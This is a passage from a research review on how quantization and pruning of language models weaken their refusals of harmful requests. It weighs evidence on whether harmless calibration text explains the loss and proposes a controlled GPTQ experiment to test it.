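| Most probable tokens, with a weak push | 8.28 | 58.6% |
| Most probable tokens, with the chosen push | 8.41 | 60.1% |

The chosen push gave the compressed model its best safety score but also its highest perplexity, so the comparison isn't quite equal. At a perplexity of 8.28, a weak push scored 58.6%, only 0.6 points more than matching all the probabilities. Safety also didn't rise steadily with the strength of the push, as five strengths between 0.1 and 1 scored 58.6%, 58.7%, 58.1%, 60.1% and 59.0%.

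The gains were smaller in other models. Compared with OSTQuant, the push added 0.8 points in Llama-2-7B, 0.7 in Mistral-7B and 0.3 in Qwen2-7B. It also lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on eleven general tasks by 1.1 points. These results weakly support the idea that a different objective alone can restore safety at equal perplexity.

The SafetyBench results are even weaker evidence about refusals, which the benchmark doesn't measure. For Qwen2-7B, Wee and colleagues also measured attack success on AdvBench, and their build did best on both benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the SafetyBench gain was only 0.3 points.

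Chen and colleagues got a larger effect with harmless prompts. They ran ordinary conversation prompts through the original Llama-2 and its 4-bit copy, then used direct preference optimization to train the copy to favour the original's replies over its own. This cut attack success on harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8%. Harmless prompts can therefore be enough to restore refusals, if the compressed model is trained to prefer the original's replies. The training also raised the copy's conversation score from 6.4 to 7.1, above the original's 6.65, so it did more than undo the damage from compression.

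### Losses without any calibration text

Magnitude pruning and NF4 use no calibration text, so a lack of harmful prompts can't explain the safety loss they cause. Magnitude pruning damaged Llama-2-7B's refusals more than Wanda did with either calibration set, and NF4 made SmolLM2-1.7B refuse fewer harmful requests.

In Kaya's tests, uncalibrated rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance at least as much as AWQ did, so that model's safety loss evidently didn't depend on harmless calibration text. Calibration on such text also doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B refused more often after uncalibrated rounding.

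Calibration could still make a loss worse. The best evidence is Kadadekar's audit, in which hidden losses of refusal were much more common in AWQ and GPTQ builds than in llama.cpp builds. But differences in software and bits per weight could also explain that gap.

The similar results for AWQ and GPTQ in that audit are another reason for caution. Four of six GPTQ builds and three of five AWQ builds met the definition of hidden danger. If calibrating on harmless text were the problem, GPTQ should lose more refusals, because it fits the calibration text more closely.

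Al Hakim and colleagues report contrary results. In one model, GPTQ lowered a safety score from 76.5 to 34.7, while AWQ lowered it only to 75.9. In another, GPTQ lowered the score by 2.3 points and AWQ by 0.4. The 42-point fall looks more like the result of a badly damaged build than a selective loss of safety, but the results for both models fit the argument by Lin and colleagues that GPTQ overfits its calibration text more than AWQ does.

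Al Hakim and colleagues found greater losses of safety in Korean and Arabic, which would also fit the mechanism if the calibration text was mostly English. But models are probably trained on fewer safety examples in those languages, so their refusals may have been weaker before compression.

### A test that changes only the text

Wee and colleagues leave the effect of calibration data on safety to future work. A researcher could test it by making several GPTQ builds of one model with the same program, number of bits and group size, replacing 0%, 1%, 10% or all of the ordinary calibration text with harmful requests and refusals. If calibration on harmless text explains the loss, refusal rates should rise with the share of harmful text. Repeating the series with AWQ would show whether any benefit depends on how closely a method fits its calibration inputs.

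The test requests should come from a different collection than the calibration requests, to avoid the overlap in the Wanda comparison. The test would also need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model calibrated on refusals might refuse more requests of every kind.

Changing the calibration text also changes the pattern of the rounding error, whatever the text's content. In Kaya's experiments, random errors of the same size as the rounding error raised or lowered compliance by as much as 7 points. If only one build is made per calibration set, a difference between builds could therefore have nothing to do with harmful content. Making several builds from different samples of ordinary text would show how much refusal rates vary by chance. Builds calibrated on harmful requests would have to differ from these by more than that to show that the content matters.
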